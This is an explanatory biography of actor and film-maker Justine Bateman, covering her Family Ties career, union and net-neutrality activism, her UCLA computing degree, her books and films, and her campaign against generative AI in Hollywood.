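# Justine Bateman's career, from Family Ties to computing, film-making and the debate over generative AI

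## Who is Justine Bateman, and what did she do before she studied computing?

Justine Bateman (born 1966) is an American actor, writer and film-maker. She became famous in the 1980s as Mallory Keaton in the television comedy Family Ties, and since 2023 she has been one of Hollywood's best-known opponents of generative AI, software that learns from existing text, images, sound or video and produces new material on request. She entered the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) at 46 and graduated in 2016 with a degree that combined computer science and digital media management. Short biographies such as World Science Festival's *Justine Bateman* present her advocacy on AI as the product of both her screen work and her computing studies. But her disputes over technology began before the degree. Between 2007 and 2009 she fought with studios, cable companies and fellow actors over who would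 control film on the internet and who would be paid for it.

### Family Ties and later acting

Family Ties ran for seven seasons, from 1982 to 1989, and Bateman appeared in all 176 episodes. Its humour came from political differences within one family. The parents were former hippies, while their son Alex, played by Michael J. Fox, was a money-minded Young Republican. Bateman played Alex's younger sister, Mallory, who cared about clothes. Those around Mallory thought she was shallow, but the series eventually revealed her to be intelligent and shrewd, as Seibold (2026) notes in *What Happened To Justine Bateman From Family Ties?*. Penguin Random House's *Justine Bateman* lists two Emmy nominations and one Golden Globe nomination, all for this part in 1986 and 1987. Bateman had a college place at 17, but her contract kept her on the show.

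In 1988 she played the lead in the film Satisfaction, alongside Julia Roberts and Liam Neeson. Her character was the singer of a mostly female rock band, and she sang on the soundtrack. After Family Ties she worked mainly in television. She starred in the American version of Men Behaving Badly (1996–97) and the cable mini-series Out of Order (2003), played opposite her brother Jason in an episode of Arrested Development (2006), and had a recurring role in Desperate Housewives. Between jobs she ran a small knitwear company for three years.

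### The writers' strike and the internet

Contracts between unions and employers set the basic terms of work in American film and television. In 2007 most screen actors belonged to the Screen Actors Guild (SAG), and about 44,000 of them also belonged to AFTRA, a smaller performers' union. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represented writers. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) represented employers and, by its own description, bargained for more than 350 producers, including the big studios and broadcast networks.

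Much of the bargaining concerned jurisdiction and residuals. Jurisdiction determines which productions count as union work. Residuals are the payments that writers, actors and directors receive when a company reuses a film or an episode after its first showing, and many people rely on them between jobs. Each new way of showing films had reopened the argument. WGA's *Today in Guild History* lists a strike in 1960 over films sold to television, another in 1973 over cable and cassettes, and more in the 1980s over home video.

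By 2007 the new outlet was the internet, which negotiators called "new media". Writers and studios disagreed about what studios owed writers for old shows streamed online, and about whether shows made for the web were union work. Talks collapsed on 25 October 2007, and the writers struck for 100 days. They won jurisdiction over new media, better residuals for ad-supported streaming, and the right to inspect the companies' online deals, according to the WGA's *How the Web Was Won*.

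Bateman took an active part in the strike and worked on "Speechless", a series of online shorts in which well-known actors showed how helpless they were without writers. The Yale Daily News reported that one short cast Laura Linney as a neurotic "actor without a script" in a spoof of Alcoholics Anonymous. In another, Amy Ryan and Patricia Clarkson acted out advertisements from a phone book. Bateman's role was fairly small. In *Sponsoring Online Scripted Content*, a 2009 trade interview, she told Beardsell that she was an associate producer.

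The shorts nevertheless changed her plans. They had reached viewers around the world without going through a studio or broadcaster, and she later told LA Currents, in *Justine Bateman, Class of 2016*, that her reaction was "This is what I've been waiting for my whole life". She reasoned that the studios' power came from controlling distribution. If anyone could now distribute a film, film-makers could do without the studios and the layers of executives who sent back "notes", or requested changes to a script.

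### FM78.tv and the web series

Within months of the strike, she founded an internet production company, FM78.tv, with Peter Murrieta, Jill Kushner and Alan Sereboff, three writers and producers she had met through it. Their first planned series was Candy, Inc., a comedy about a woman whose father makes her work in his sweet factory. In *Q&A* (2008), an interview with the online-video news site Tubefilter, Bateman described about three hours of material, cut into weekly pieces of eight to ten minutes. Viewers would be able to click through to other story lines while they watched. She hoped a confectionery company would sponsor the series, much as single sponsors had paid for early television, and she promised the actors, writers and directors residuals from later advertising income. She thought it "abhorrent" that the AMPTP wanted to abolish residuals.

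FM78.tv could distribute its shows for free, but it had trouble finding the money a studio would have supplied. When Tubefilter (2009) reported on the company again the following April, Candy, Inc. had still not launched. The company's showpiece was The Molls Show, a series of ten-minute episodes that Molly McAleer wrote, performed, shot and edited herself. The Palm Pre, a new phone, sponsored the third episode, but the show was very different from the star-led drama of the original pitch.

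Easy to Assemble came closer to what Bateman had in mind. Her friend Illeana Douglas created this web comedy, IKEA paid for it, and Bateman acted in it and became one of its producers. Its second season drew more than 5.1 million views. Her character hosted a talk show called "40 and Bitter", and when IKEA wanted a website and blog for the fictional show, Bateman and Douglas had to build them. She told Beardsell that a performer on an internet project had better bring another skill as well. She then presented an internet talk show, Wake Up and Get Real, with the fashion publicist Kelly Cutrone until June 2011. By then she was known as an expert on digital entertainment and was regularly invited to speak on panels, but she later told LA Currents that investors kept saying her ideas were four years ahead of their time.

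### The Senate hearing of April 2008

On 22 April 2008, when FM78.tv was a few months old, Bateman appeared before the US Senate Commerce Committee to discuss net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must carry all lawful content without blocking it, slowing it or charging for priority. Senators Byron Dorgan and Olympia Snowe had a bill to write the principle into law. Comcast, a large cable company, had recently admitted to interfering with customers who shared files online.

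In her written evidence, *Statement for Justine Bateman* (2008), Bateman wrote that creativity in film and television was "rampant" when she began acting. She blamed its decline on media consolidation, which she attributed largely to the repeal of the "financial interest and syndication rules". These rules had kept the production and distribution of television programmes in separate hands. By her account, once the same few companies did both, they insisted on owning the shows as well. More executives gave more notes, until a script had "no artistic voice, no point of view" left, and jobs became scarcer. She thought a series like Family Ties might never get on the air in 2008.

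Bateman then presented the internet as a way out for film-makers. Audiences were already leaving for the internet and video games, she said, citing 8 billion online video streams in May 2007 alone. FM78.tv was meant to follow them. She compared traditional media to a covered swimming pool. The wild ducks that used to visit her own pool had gone to find open water, and she said film-makers were doing the same. She expected a "creative renaissance" online and a new class of small businesses that owned their own work.

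That route could close if providers were able to charge websites for carriage or speed, because a site's success would then depend on what it could pay. Google had started in a garage and eBay as a hobbyist's project, and she asked how far either would have got under such a system. Such a charge made her think of "extortion". After the hearing, Senator Jim DeMint asked how FM78.tv would fare if nobody could guarantee the quality of its video. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of the Internet* (2012), she replied that a small company depended on the absence of priority lanes, because the large media companies would always be able to outbid it for one.

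She was less convincing on regulation. She wrote that net neutrality "is NOT government regulation" because the government would only be stating its intention that Americans continue to have free access to content. When she spoke to the senators, she softened this to say that she believed it was not regulation. The Technology Liberation Front's *Justine Bateman, Net Neutrality & Celebrity Witnesses* (2008), a blog post published the same day by an opponent of the bill, answered that if neutrality were not regulation, nobody would need a law to enforce it. That seems right. Her position was also odd because her own history of television blamed the damage on the repeal of a regulation. She was franker in her written reply to DeMint, arguing that private companies had built the network with almost no public oversight and that the least the government could do was stop them from interfering with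 lawful content.

Bateman accepted that the internet had made it easier to steal films, but she did not want a remedy that might shut out newcomers. She wrote that the market could find solutions such as digital watermarking, which hides an identifying mark in a file. When Senator Amy Klobuchar, a former prosecutor, asked her to expand on that, Bateman replied that she was "not as well versed on the technological aspects" and talked about funding instead. If a sponsor had paid for a show and its product appeared in the story, she said, the makers would "actually want your stuff scraped and put on other servers", because every copy would spread the advertisement further. The copying she welcomed left the film whole and its funding in place, a condition that would matter again when AI companies began to gather films and scripts as training material.

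Kyle McSlarrow, who spoke for the cable industry, disputed the danger Bateman described. He told the committee that there was "zero evidence" of anticompetitive conduct and that nobody was blocking any of the witnesses' websites. The Comcast affair is evidence against such a sweeping denial. But when DeMint asked Patric Verrone, the president of the WGA's western branch and Bateman's ally at the hearing, for a case of a provider blocking a writer's work, Verrone could not give one. For film-makers, the toll was still a forecast, based on what network executives had said they would like to charge.

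Some critics objected to her testifying in Congress at all. LAist's *Justine Bateman, 'Drunk College Students' Team Up to Save the Internet* asked whether this was the best Hollywood could do and made fun of the FM78.tv website, then a placeholder page that credited "drunken college students". The Technology Liberation Front post made the more serious complaint that celebrities attract cameras but offer little help in drafting laws. It cited research by Harry Strine, who found that almost 25% of the questions and comments put to celebrity witnesses in Congress were expressions of hospitality, sympathy or high regard, compared with 8% for other witnesses.

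Klobuchar's question about watermarking gives that complaint some support. But Bateman owned a business that the bill would affect, and she knew from experience how networks had come to treat scripts. Her larger claims about the industry needed evidence beyond her own experience. According to the same blog post, the number of American television channels had grown from 70 in 1990 to 565 in 2006, while the share owned by cable operators had fallen from 50% to 14.9%. Dorgan cited a different count from a witness at an earlier hearing, in which the same five or six large companies owned about 42 of the 48 channels in one basic cable package. Dorgan's figure is closer to Bateman's complaint because it covers media companies of every kind, but it describes a single package in California.

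### The Screen Actors Guild board

Throughout this period Bateman also sat on the national board of the Screen Actors Guild (SAG). She was one of 13 new members from Hollywood in the election that Eggerton reported in *SAG Elects New Board Members*, and her three-year term ran to 2009. The actors' contract with the studios was due to expire on 30 June 2008, and new media was again the hardest issue. That July the board voted 68 to 0 that no SAG agreement should authorise non-union work, and that actors should receive fair pay when any work made under a SAG contract was reused, whatever its budget. SAG told members that the resolution was guidance for its negotiators.

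AFTRA had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the studios. SAG's leaders thought the terms were too weak and set aside up to $150,000 to persuade people who belonged to both unions to vote against the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AFTRA doesn't take direction from SAG*. AFTRA's members ratified it anyway, leaving SAG to hold out alone. Moderates then gained control of SAG's board and dismissed its executive director in January 2009. On 19 April, the board endorsed a two-year contract by 53.38% to 46.62%.

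The new contract partly covered the internet. The terms that the Screen Actors Guild (2009) published included residuals for films and programmes streamed with advertising, and for web shows derived from existing series. SAG also gained jurisdiction over expensive original web productions. The contract covered a low-budget original production only if it employed at least one performer whom the union already covered, so studios could still make such shows with an entirely non-union cast. Performers would receive no residuals from most shows made for the internet, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Screen Actors Guild board narrowly OKs new contract*. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2009), which was critical of both factions, hardline opponents called the result "a residual-free/non-union zone in New Media". They expected programmes to move online and work under these exceptions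 to become normal.

Supporters of the deal pointed out that by the spring of 2009 actors had worked for almost a year without a contract, in a recession, while the other guilds had settled. The deal raised pay and pension contributions by a combined 3.5% at once and wages by 3.5% a year later, and it gave SAG at least a template for covering internet work. Supporters cared most about the expiry date of June 2011, which would let actors bargain alongside the writers, the directors and AFTRA. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel, writing in Digital Media Law (2009), argued that SAG had to bargain for that date only because the hardliners had delayed for ten months, and that it got the date partly by accepting a low settlement of other wage claims. Another year of refusal might have won better internet terms, but it is hard to see what leverage SAG would have had.

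The members sided with the moderates and ratified the contract on 9 June 2009 by 78% to 22%, according to the Screen Actors Guild's *SAG Members Overwhelmingly Ratify TV/Theatrical Contracts* (2009). Only 35.26% of about 110,000 ballots were returned, which the union described as above-average turnout, so roughly 30,000 people voted yes. Even in Hollywood, where opposition was strongest, 70.7% voted yes.

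Bateman resigned in July, shortly before her term ended. In her letter, quoted in *Bateman resigns from SAG's national board*, she called the contract "the worst deal I have ever seen". She accused AFTRA of undercutting SAG for years and SAG's own members of ignoring the migration from old media to new. She predicted that about half of working actors would leave the business as a result, but the quoted passages offer no evidence for that figure. The 2009 contract did have a gap in its internet terms, because actors in most original web series could expect no residuals when the show ran again. Bateman, by contrast, had promised residuals to the cast of Candy, Inc. before she had the money to film it. In 2023, while advising the merged union SAG-AFTRA on AI, she attacked another of its contracts, as LaborPress reported in *Union AI Advisor Justine Bateman Speaks Out Against SAG-AFTRA Deal*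 (2023).

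## What did she study at UCLA, and how much of it was computer science?

When Bateman applied to college at 17, she planned to study on the East Coast and return to Los Angeles occasionally to film an episode of Family Ties. *Justine Bateman moves from acting to academia* (Schallert, 2014), an article in UCLA's student newspaper, reports that the show's supervising producer told her, "Honey, you can't go", because Paramount Studios had her under contract. In a profile UCLA published the same school year, Bateman said that school had always been the most important thing to her and that she had never imagined being unable to go.

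### Why she went back

By her mid-forties she had less acting work to give up. She said in a 2023 podcast interview, Here's the Thing's *Justine Bateman Talks About A.I. and the Threat to Writers and Actors*, that she didn't win any parts by auditioning for five years after the 2007–08 writers' strike, though she still had her recurring part in Desperate Housewives. This confused and upset her, because she had worked steadily until then and thought she was acting better than ever. In 2013 she had made the lack of new parts sound more like her own choice, telling LA Currents, "I can't audition anymore. I just completely ran out of gas."

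Her other reason was that she had failed to raise money for her digital projects. When her interviewer at LA Currents assumed that companies wanted "multi-platform" work, Bateman disagreed: "They want to sell the same thing five times." She found it strange that film-makers treated the iPad as a small television, when viewers could touch the picture and move things around on it.

She also needed a job. Whatever keywords she typed into the recruitment site Monster.com, half the vacancies were for programmers and developers, so she decided that she might as well become a programmer. In early 2013 she said she had no master plan beyond finding work, but in January 2014 she told Schallert that she hoped to start a company that would use technology to advance entertainment.

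### Four years as a student

Bateman sat in on UCLA classes for about a year before she applied in 2011. She entered in autumn 2012, aged 46, as one of the oldest freshmen UCLA had ever enrolled. Older students usually spend two years at a community college and then transfer. Bateman could have done the same, but she wanted the full four years at UCLA. In the five years before UCLA profiled her, it took an average of 36 transfer students over the age of 40 a year.

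Her first-year classes included Vikings, engineering ethics, chemistry and computer science, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Justine Bateman: Mom and UCLA freshman* (2013). She also took calculus. At first she understood nothing in the chemistry textbook, so she reread it, watched videos and went to five extra discussion groups in little more than a week. She was used to the arts, and it frustrated her that exams rewarded exact answers and gave little credit for understanding the idea. She still got two A-pluses and an A-minus in one quarter, according to grades she listed on her blog and ABC News Radio's *Justine Bateman, 47, Goes Back to College* (2013) reported.

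Bateman wrote on her Tumblr blog, Get A College Life, about dull pencils, late-night coding and people who ate smelly food in the library. E! News quoted her discovery that she could go "from an 'F' to a 'B'" in the last 15 minutes of an exam. O'Sullivan's *Family Ties' Justine Bateman Freshman At UCLA* describes a post about the time she stopped a calculus lecture to complain that her classmates' chatter was drowning out the professor. The room went quiet, and she supposed that they all hated her.

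Much of the blog was about other people. In a section called Smarty Pants Women, nearly two dozen women from the United States, Canada and Britain described going to college later in life. Laura Langston's husband had forbidden her to study while they had children to look after. She took a degree anyway, divorced, finished a master's at 51 and won a place on a doctoral programme. Towards the end of her own degree, Bateman invited stories from all her readers. Mitchell (2025) reproduced the story he sent her in May 2016 in *Thoughts on Justine Bateman*. He had dropped computer science as a student because he could not get a program to play Connect Four, but later became a software engineer by way of linguistics.

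Bateman's professors noticed how hard she worked. Michael Colacurcio, an English professor in his fiftieth year of teaching, called her "one of the most terrifyingly motivated students I've ever had". He taught her first UCLA class and became her main degree adviser. David Smallberg, who helped run the undergraduate programmes in computer science, thought she was more focused than many students because she knew what she wanted the work for. Paige Fox, a computer science and linguistics student, met her in a class that Bateman was auditing, and the two did homework together and rarely missed a professor's office hours. Colacurcio's remark comes from the university's own publicity, and neither professor was assessing her as a programmer, so their comments are better evidence of her effort than of her technical level.

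### A degree of her own design

During her first year at UCLA, Bateman applied to switch into the standard computer science major, but the university turned her down, according to ABC News Radio, citing her blog. The report gave no reason. By January 2014, UCLA had approved an individual major in digital media management and computer science, which combined core computing courses with economics, business management, technology and public policy. The refusal may have prompted the new plan, although the mix of subjects also suited what she wanted to do.

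Individual majors are rare at UCLA. *Creating personal major an option* (Bishop, 2003) reported that about half a dozen students a year took one in the early 2000s. Applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.4 out of 4 and two tenured professors as sponsors, according to Daily Bruin (2001), which quoted a college counsellor who said the programme was "not a short-cut". UCLA's *Design Your Own Major (Individual Major)* (2025) sets similar but more detailed rules. Students must write a proposal of 15 to 20 pages, explain why no existing major would do, take 12 to 15 advanced courses and finish with a thesis. They may not use the scheme to avoid the requirements of a departmental major.

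Under the 2025 rules, most of the courses in such a degree should come from departments that offer a major in UCLA's College of Letters and Science, and the computer science department belongs to the engineering school. If the same rule applied in 2014, at most seven of Bateman's advanced courses could have been in computer science, even if she took the full 15. That limit doesn't count introductory programming classes. Both advisers should now belong to the College too, which, if it was also the case in 2014, would help to explain why her main adviser was an English professor.

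Neither Bateman nor UCLA appears to have published a full list of her courses. The most specific description, from a Fast Company profile quoted in Boing Boing's *"Family Ties" star Justine Bateman, 48, returns to college* (2014), is that she was slogging through "everything from Java to C++ to CS111". Java and C++ are programming languages. CS111, according to the UCLA catalogue entry that a Boing Boing reader posted, was a course on operating systems, the software that shares out a computer's processor, memory and storage among programs. It required three earlier computer science courses and 15 hours of work a week, including lectures and labs. So Bateman had probably taken at least four computer science courses by the end of 2014, including CS111, a demanding course that computer science majors also take.

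Other parts of the degree had little to do with programming. She told UCLA that she wanted to understand "how the coding works and the economics behind a project". She saw great potential in touch screens and in augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a view of the real world, and wanted to find new ways for audiences to interact with entertainment online. She already knew writers, producers and advertisers, and expected to find software and hardware engineers among her classmates. Her plan suited a producer who understood technology well enough to direct a technical team. In 2014 she said she knew what she wanted to do for the next ten years, but after graduating she turned mainly to books and films.

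She finished her degree in June 2016, and the student newspaper marked it with a video, Carbonell-Kiamtia and Sto.Tomas's *Get A College Life* (2016). UCLA awards individual majors as a Bachelor of Arts, according to the careers site Gladeo's *Bachelor of Arts in Individual Field of Concentration*. Her thesis does not seem to be public. She probably had the thesis in mind when she said in Spine's *Justine Bateman on Writing & Designing Fame* that an early, academic draft of her first book had been turning into "another dissertation".

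### What the credential is worth

Some sources soon shortened the title of the degree to its second half, computer science. Masters (2018) did so in a radio interview, *Justine Bateman on her new book, 'Fame'*, well before Bateman was known for her views on AI. In 2023 LAist did the same, and so did the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum in a podcast, *Justine Bateman's Fight Against Generative AI In Hollywood*. Variety's *'This Is an Existential Threat'* and the World Science Festival were among those that kept the full title. Bateman has also used the short form, saying on Here's the Thing, "I love tech, I have a computer science degree."

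Computer science is in the title of her degree and she took serious courses in it, so calling it a computer science degree is not false. But that description suggests the standard major, which she applied for and did not get, and it leaves out the business and policy half of her studies. That half is arguably just as relevant to a dispute over who gets paid when studios adopt a new technology.

Her training means she can write code and knows how software works internally. On Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic* in 2023, she described "a somewhat recent education in coding" and added, "I had AI classes and all that". She did not say which classes or how many. Her published biographies mention no research on AI and no job building it, so "computer scientist" is the wrong term for her if it means someone who does that kind of work.

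When Bateman was at UCLA, between 2012 and 2016, an introductory AI course typically covered search, logic, planning and reasoning with probabilities, often with some machine learning. A student could learn how a program improves from examples. It makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts its internal numbers and tries again, many thousands of times. Companies still train generative models this way, which is why a model's output depends so heavily on its training material. Bateman describes generative AI as a program that blends whatever people have fed into it, a description that requires little more knowledge than this.

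Bateman could not have studied the systems she later opposed while she was at UCLA. ChatGPT and similar text generators use the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017, a year after she graduated. Two of the main methods for generating images appeared while she was a student: generative adversarial networks in 2014 and an early form of diffusion model in 2015. But these were new research, and few undergraduates would have studied them in class. Systems that could produce convincing images and fluent text on request came several years later. Anything she knew about these systems in 2023 she must have learned after leaving UCLA, as most working programmers had to.

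People with similar training have reached the opposite conclusion about Hollywood. Jay Obernolte, a US congressman who studied computer science and AI, appeared in the same Emerson Collective series. He argued that AI would make scripts and pilot episodes much cheaper, and that studios might respond by making far more shows, giving writers more work. Bateman expected the savings to come from no longer paying writers, actors and crews. They disagreed about how studios would respond to cheaper production, and her years in the business are more relevant to that question than her programming courses.

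## What do her books and films say?

Bateman left UCLA in 2016 with a degree she meant to use in digital entertainment. Within two and a half years she had directed two short films and published a book, but by her own account she had only postponed the earlier plan. In Exit 6 Film Festival's *Justine Bateman on having the hustle of a director* (2019), an interview from the shoot of her first feature, she said the degree was for "layered projects" that would combine technology and entertainment. Writers have had to make their scripts linear because cinemas and television channels show a story from beginning to end, but on a touch screen, she said, a script could branch like a tree. It would still be one large story, not a "choose your own adventure", and the technology would change how a writer could arrange it.

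She put these projects off because she had a couple of ordinary films to make first and suspected that, once she started on the projects, she would not want to go back. She had wanted to direct since she was 19 and had been saving scripts on her computer since the early 2000s, but she told several interviewers that the timing never felt right until she graduated at 50. That explains little, and she admitted there had been no "master plan". Money may also have mattered, since investors had turned down her digital ideas for years, whereas her first short cost about $1,500. Her published biographies mention no layered project since.

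### Fame

Fame: The Hijacking of Reality came out in October 2018. Publishers had wanted a celebrity memoir, but Bateman began an academic study. She interviewed 18 famous people, transcribed 40 hours of conversation and applied sociological theories to their experiences and her own, as she told Spine. She gave up that version halfway through and took Michael Herr's Dispatches as her model. That book, about reporting on the Vietnam War, had made her feel she was inside the body of someone living through it. She kept some of the theory and the outline of her study, which followed fame from its arrival to its loss. But she wrote the book as a fast monologue addressed to the reader, full of sentence fragments, swearing and words in capitals.

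Her account of fame begins with how other people treated her. When she was a teenager, adults nodded gravely at whatever she said and laughed at her jokes. She knew she had not earned this, but it felt good, and she became so used to performing that she stopped asking other people about themselves. Daily Herald's *Book review* describes strangers reacting to her image and ignoring her. People in a lift discussed her hair as if she could not hear them. A club turned her away when she was 21, despite her valid driving licence, because "Mallory's not 21". She was constantly on guard with fans. At 20 she was afraid to speak her mind in case people called her "difficult", and only later decided that the powerful people around her had been afraid too.

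Bateman thinks that society creates and maintains fame, and that the public's part in it has changed. Before the 1990s, she writes, people did not generally covet fame or feel ashamed of lacking it. Reality television, which she calls "the cancer of America", and then the internet offered everybody a version of fame. They also exposed famous people to anonymous abuse, whereas a fan in the 1980s had to sit down and write a letter. The Daily Herald's reviewer found her more convincing when she described her own experience than when she made these broad claims about society.

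Bateman writes at length about losing fame. A photographer on a red carpet asked her to step aside so he could photograph someone better known. In a chapter called "LEPER", more famous guests at an event lean away from her as if she might contaminate them. She writes, in a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly's *Fame* (2018), that even an obituary will list the peak of a person's fame and omit almost everything else. She concludes that pursuing fame "will shut your true self off".

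Publishers Weekly called *Fame* "blisteringly honest". Kirkus Reviews also admired the book, but its reviewer thought Bateman had never recovered from the hurt of becoming much less famous. The Daily Herald found it insightful but rambling in places, and called some of its theories "half-baked", including the one about which roles society accepts for women whose celebrity has faded.

### Face

Fame also describes the episode that led to her second book. In 2009, when Bateman was in her early forties, she searched for her name on Google, which suggested adding "looks old". She then read strangers' comments about her, including "sea hag" and "meth addict". The criticism surprised her all the more because, as a teenager, she had wanted to look like the older actresses in Italian and French films of the 1960s and 1970s.

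*Face: One Square Foot of Skin* followed in April 2021. Its 47 short stories draw on Bateman's experiences and those of about 25 people she interviewed. The narrators are women of various ages and professions. She added a first-person introduction, and Manhattan Book Review's review of the book treats the last story as directly autobiographical.

Bateman wanted to know why anyone should find an older face "horrible" and feel compelled to "fix" it. She thinks people should get rid of the fear attached to the face. "Deal with the fear before you cut your face," she told Swinson in *"The Kuleshov Effect" Writer/Director Justine Bateman on 'Violet'*. In AARP's *Justine Bateman, 57, on Aging*, she said many women had not known that they "could opt out of this idea that their faces are broken".

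But women can lose work for looking older, particularly in acting, so the fear of it is not irrational. Bateman deals with the unfairness in the book, including the gentler treatment of ageing men. In interviews, however, she has tended to recommend a private remedy. Speaking of herself more generally, she told Uproxx, in *Justine Bateman On Why She Has A Lot On Her Mind*, "I don't want to change anyone's behavior around me". She wanted to get rid of her own "buttons", so that nothing anyone said could affect her. That could spare a woman much misery, but it would not get her hired.

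Kirkus Reviews gave *Face* a starred review, calling the stories "occasionally disjointed" but impressive when taken together. A reader on LibraryThing complained that Bateman had tried so hard to avoid jargon and theory that it was difficult to tell what points she was making. She later adapted the book as a screenplay, which was a finalist in Francis Ford Coppola's 2023 Zoetrope contest, according to a festival biography.

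### Five Minutes and Violet

Bateman's first short, Five Minutes, is a ten-minute comedy about parents doing a talking and listening exercise at a progressive elementary school. Tom has to listen to Ann, but his attention drifts to the other conversations in the room. When it is his turn to talk, he invents a dramatic story to make sure she listens. Bateman shot the film in one day at one location, and the actors brought their own clothes and did their own make-up. It opened at the Toronto festival in 2017 and played at Tribeca in New York the next year. Short of the Week (2019), a website that selects short films, called it "just so damn funny".

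The film helped her raise money for a second short, PUSH, and the two together attracted money, actors and crew for Violet. She had written Violet in 2011, before she entered UCLA. In an interview with Fade to Her, she said she chose it as her first feature because she might only ever get to make one. Raising the money took a year and a half. Her manager, Larry Hummel, kept a spreadsheet of everyone they could think of with any connection to money, including "wealthy widows", and the two of them worked through it every day.

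They began shooting in August 2019. The South by Southwest festival in Texas selected Violet for March 2020, but the pandemic forced the festival to cancel, and the film premiered there online a year later. Relativity Media bought the North American rights in July 2021 and released the film in a few cinemas on 29 October and on demand on 9 November.

Violet (Olivia Munn) is a senior executive at a Los Angeles film company. She hears a man in her head, the Voice (Justin Theroux), who insults her and warns her of disaster if she does what she wants. She has obeyed him for so long that she no longer feels like herself. Her boss, Tom, gets her to pitch her dream project, an adaptation of a book of poems called Fox Run. According to The Moveable Fest's *SXSW 2021 Review* (2021), he has no intention of making it and is merely amused by her excitement.

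After a bad day at the office, Violet comes home to Red, a screenwriter and old friend who shares the house, and is tempted to confide in him. White handwriting across the picture reads "I want to tell you everything." The Voice, heard on the soundtrack, orders her to stop because, as Screen Daily explains, talking about it would make her seem weak. The audience reads what she wants and hears what she fears, but Red is aware of neither. In other conversations, Bateman cuts briefly to rotting flesh or a punch in the face when the Voice is cruel. As the pressure builds, a hum grows louder and the screen turns red to show Violet going numb.

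The script contained only the Voice and the red tint. Near the end of the edit, Bateman felt that viewers were missing Violet's desperate need to escape, so she wrote it on the screen in her own handwriting. She also roughly doubled the Voice's lines. She made the Voice male so that it would differ as much as possible from Munn's. "It's not a comment on men," she said in Moviefone's *Female Filmmakers in Focus (TIFF Edition)*. Her sound editors placed the Voice in a different part of the cinema from the other actors' voices. She wanted viewers to hear the thoughts as if another person had spoken them, because hearing her own that way had taught her to doubt them.

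Rotten Tomatoes counts 83% of 80 reviews of *Violet* as favourable, including mildly favourable ones. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gave it 61 out of 100 from 13 reviews. TheWrap admired how Bateman built an aspirational drama like "an experimental horror film". Christy Lemire gave it two stars out of four and wished Bateman had let the truth in her story "speak for itself". Screen Daily praised Munn and thought the central idea clever, but found it tiresome in the last third, as Violet repeatedly defeated the Voice.

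Hammer to Nail (2021), whose critic thought Violet was the best film at the festival, said the effects were supposed to be distracting and suffocating. That is a fair answer to critics who simply found the film uncomfortable, but it doesn't address Screen Daily's complaint that the device wore out once Violet began to win.

### Fear in the three works

In her interview with Swinson, Bateman described Fame, Face and Violet as "a good trio because it really is all about fear". She said that when she was younger she made many decisions out of fear and felt that she was not being herself. At first she assumed that some people were simply born confident, but then she found a way to change. When she had a fearful thought, she imagined someone else saying it and asked whether it was true. If the fear persisted, she kept asking what would happen next. Her usual example is the thought that nobody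 will talk to you at a party if you wear a certain shirt. She said the questions may eventually lead to "You will die", and that saying this aloud makes the thought easier to dismiss.

Violet fits this description best, because Bateman wrote it to pass the method on. Face also fits it closely. Fame fits less well, because much of the harm in it comes from how other people treat someone famous, and the fear is often a reasonable response to that treatment. Five Minutes hardly fits, because Tom lies to get an audience. Bateman wrote the script of Violet seven years before Fame appeared, so she did not arrive at the idea by writing the books.

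Bateman overstated the case when she told the Exit 6 Film Festival that every critical thought is false and that doing the opposite will probably put a person on the right track. In her own film, Tom fires Violet when she finally answers him back in front of the office, so the Voice was right that defiance was risky. Bateman then has financiers put Violet in charge of production at a new company, where she can make Fox Run, and Violet also starts a relationship with Red. A viewer without rich contacts might reasonably be more careful. Bateman was more modest with Moviefone, suggesting that people try Violet's methods as an experiment and go back to what they were doing if the methods don't work.

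### LOOK and FEEL

Bateman's next two features, LOOK and FEEL, had their first screenings in March 2025 at the festival she founded for films made without generative AI. Film Threat's *Final Day of the Credo 23 Film Festival Features the Finest* (2025) lists LOOK as a world premiere on 30 March. Penguin Random House describes both films as avant-garde, but Bateman, who produced them, seems to have published little about their stories or how she made them. They were probably not the branching projects she had described in 2019, since an audience in a hall sees a film in a fixed order. Their selection is weak evidence of their quality, because Bateman was also the festival's director.

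## How did she come to speak publicly about generative AI?

Bateman traces her alarm about generative AI to a conversation with a friend, a talented video artist and editor who was trying out AI animation. She asked how much of it he was illustrating himself, and he said none. In July 2023 she told Emerson Collective that this had happened "some months ago". It was probably before the spring, because she later said she had been campaigning since about March.

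His answer worried her because she already disliked how streaming companies treated films and series. For 10 or 15 years it had bothered her to hear them called "content", and she thought the companies had started to design shows around data on viewers' habits. Someone she knew had a series, and the note he got most often was that it was "not second screen enough", meaning too demanding for people who were also looking at their phones. Studios were also making many sequels and remakes. Bateman concluded that the companies had reduced film-making to something a program could do, and her friend had just shown her such a program. In 2008 she had complained to the Senate about executives whose notes spoiled scripts, but at that time the executives still needed writers.

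### How she explains the technology

Bateman tells people that AI is "just a program". If you feed it as many books as possible and ask for a mystery novel, she says, it will return "an amalgamation of what you fed it". If none of the books were mysteries, it won't quite be able to write one. She calls AI "Automatic Imitation". Screen Daily reported that the website of Credo 23, the organisation she founded in 2023 to certify films made without AI, compared AI to a blender that can produce nothing on its own.

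Bateman called generative AI "theft" in a Fox News report on the launch of her film festival. She is right that these systems depend on existing work, and companies trained many models on such work without the makers' consent.

The blender comparison is too simple, because a trained model has learned patterns that it can apply to requests for things that aren't in its training material. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, uses a similar definition in its glossary for members. Bateman's example of a film that viewers might order from an AI system had a panda and a unicorn saving the world in a rocket ship, with Bill Murray in the cast. Nobody had made that film, so she evidently expected AI to produce more than copies.

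Ari Melenciano, an artist who works with image generators, said on the same podcast that their output was a mash-up but that "that mashup is something new". She added that human artists also draw on what other people have made. Bateman's description of the technology does not establish her claim that generative AI can only rehash the past, because the way a model learns does not determine how original its output can be. She has also said that Hollywood's remakes amount to "doing AI by hand", which implies that human authorship does not guarantee originality.

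### From the writers' strike to the actors' union

The WGA went on strike on 2 May 2023. It had asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts, and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The AMPTP rejected both proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. Bateman, a WGA member, took this to mean that the studios had already begun to replace writers. But the AMPTP's stated reason, quoted in LAist's *Why Justine Bateman Worries That With AI 'Basically Everyone Will Be Replaced'*, was that AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions" and needed more discussion.

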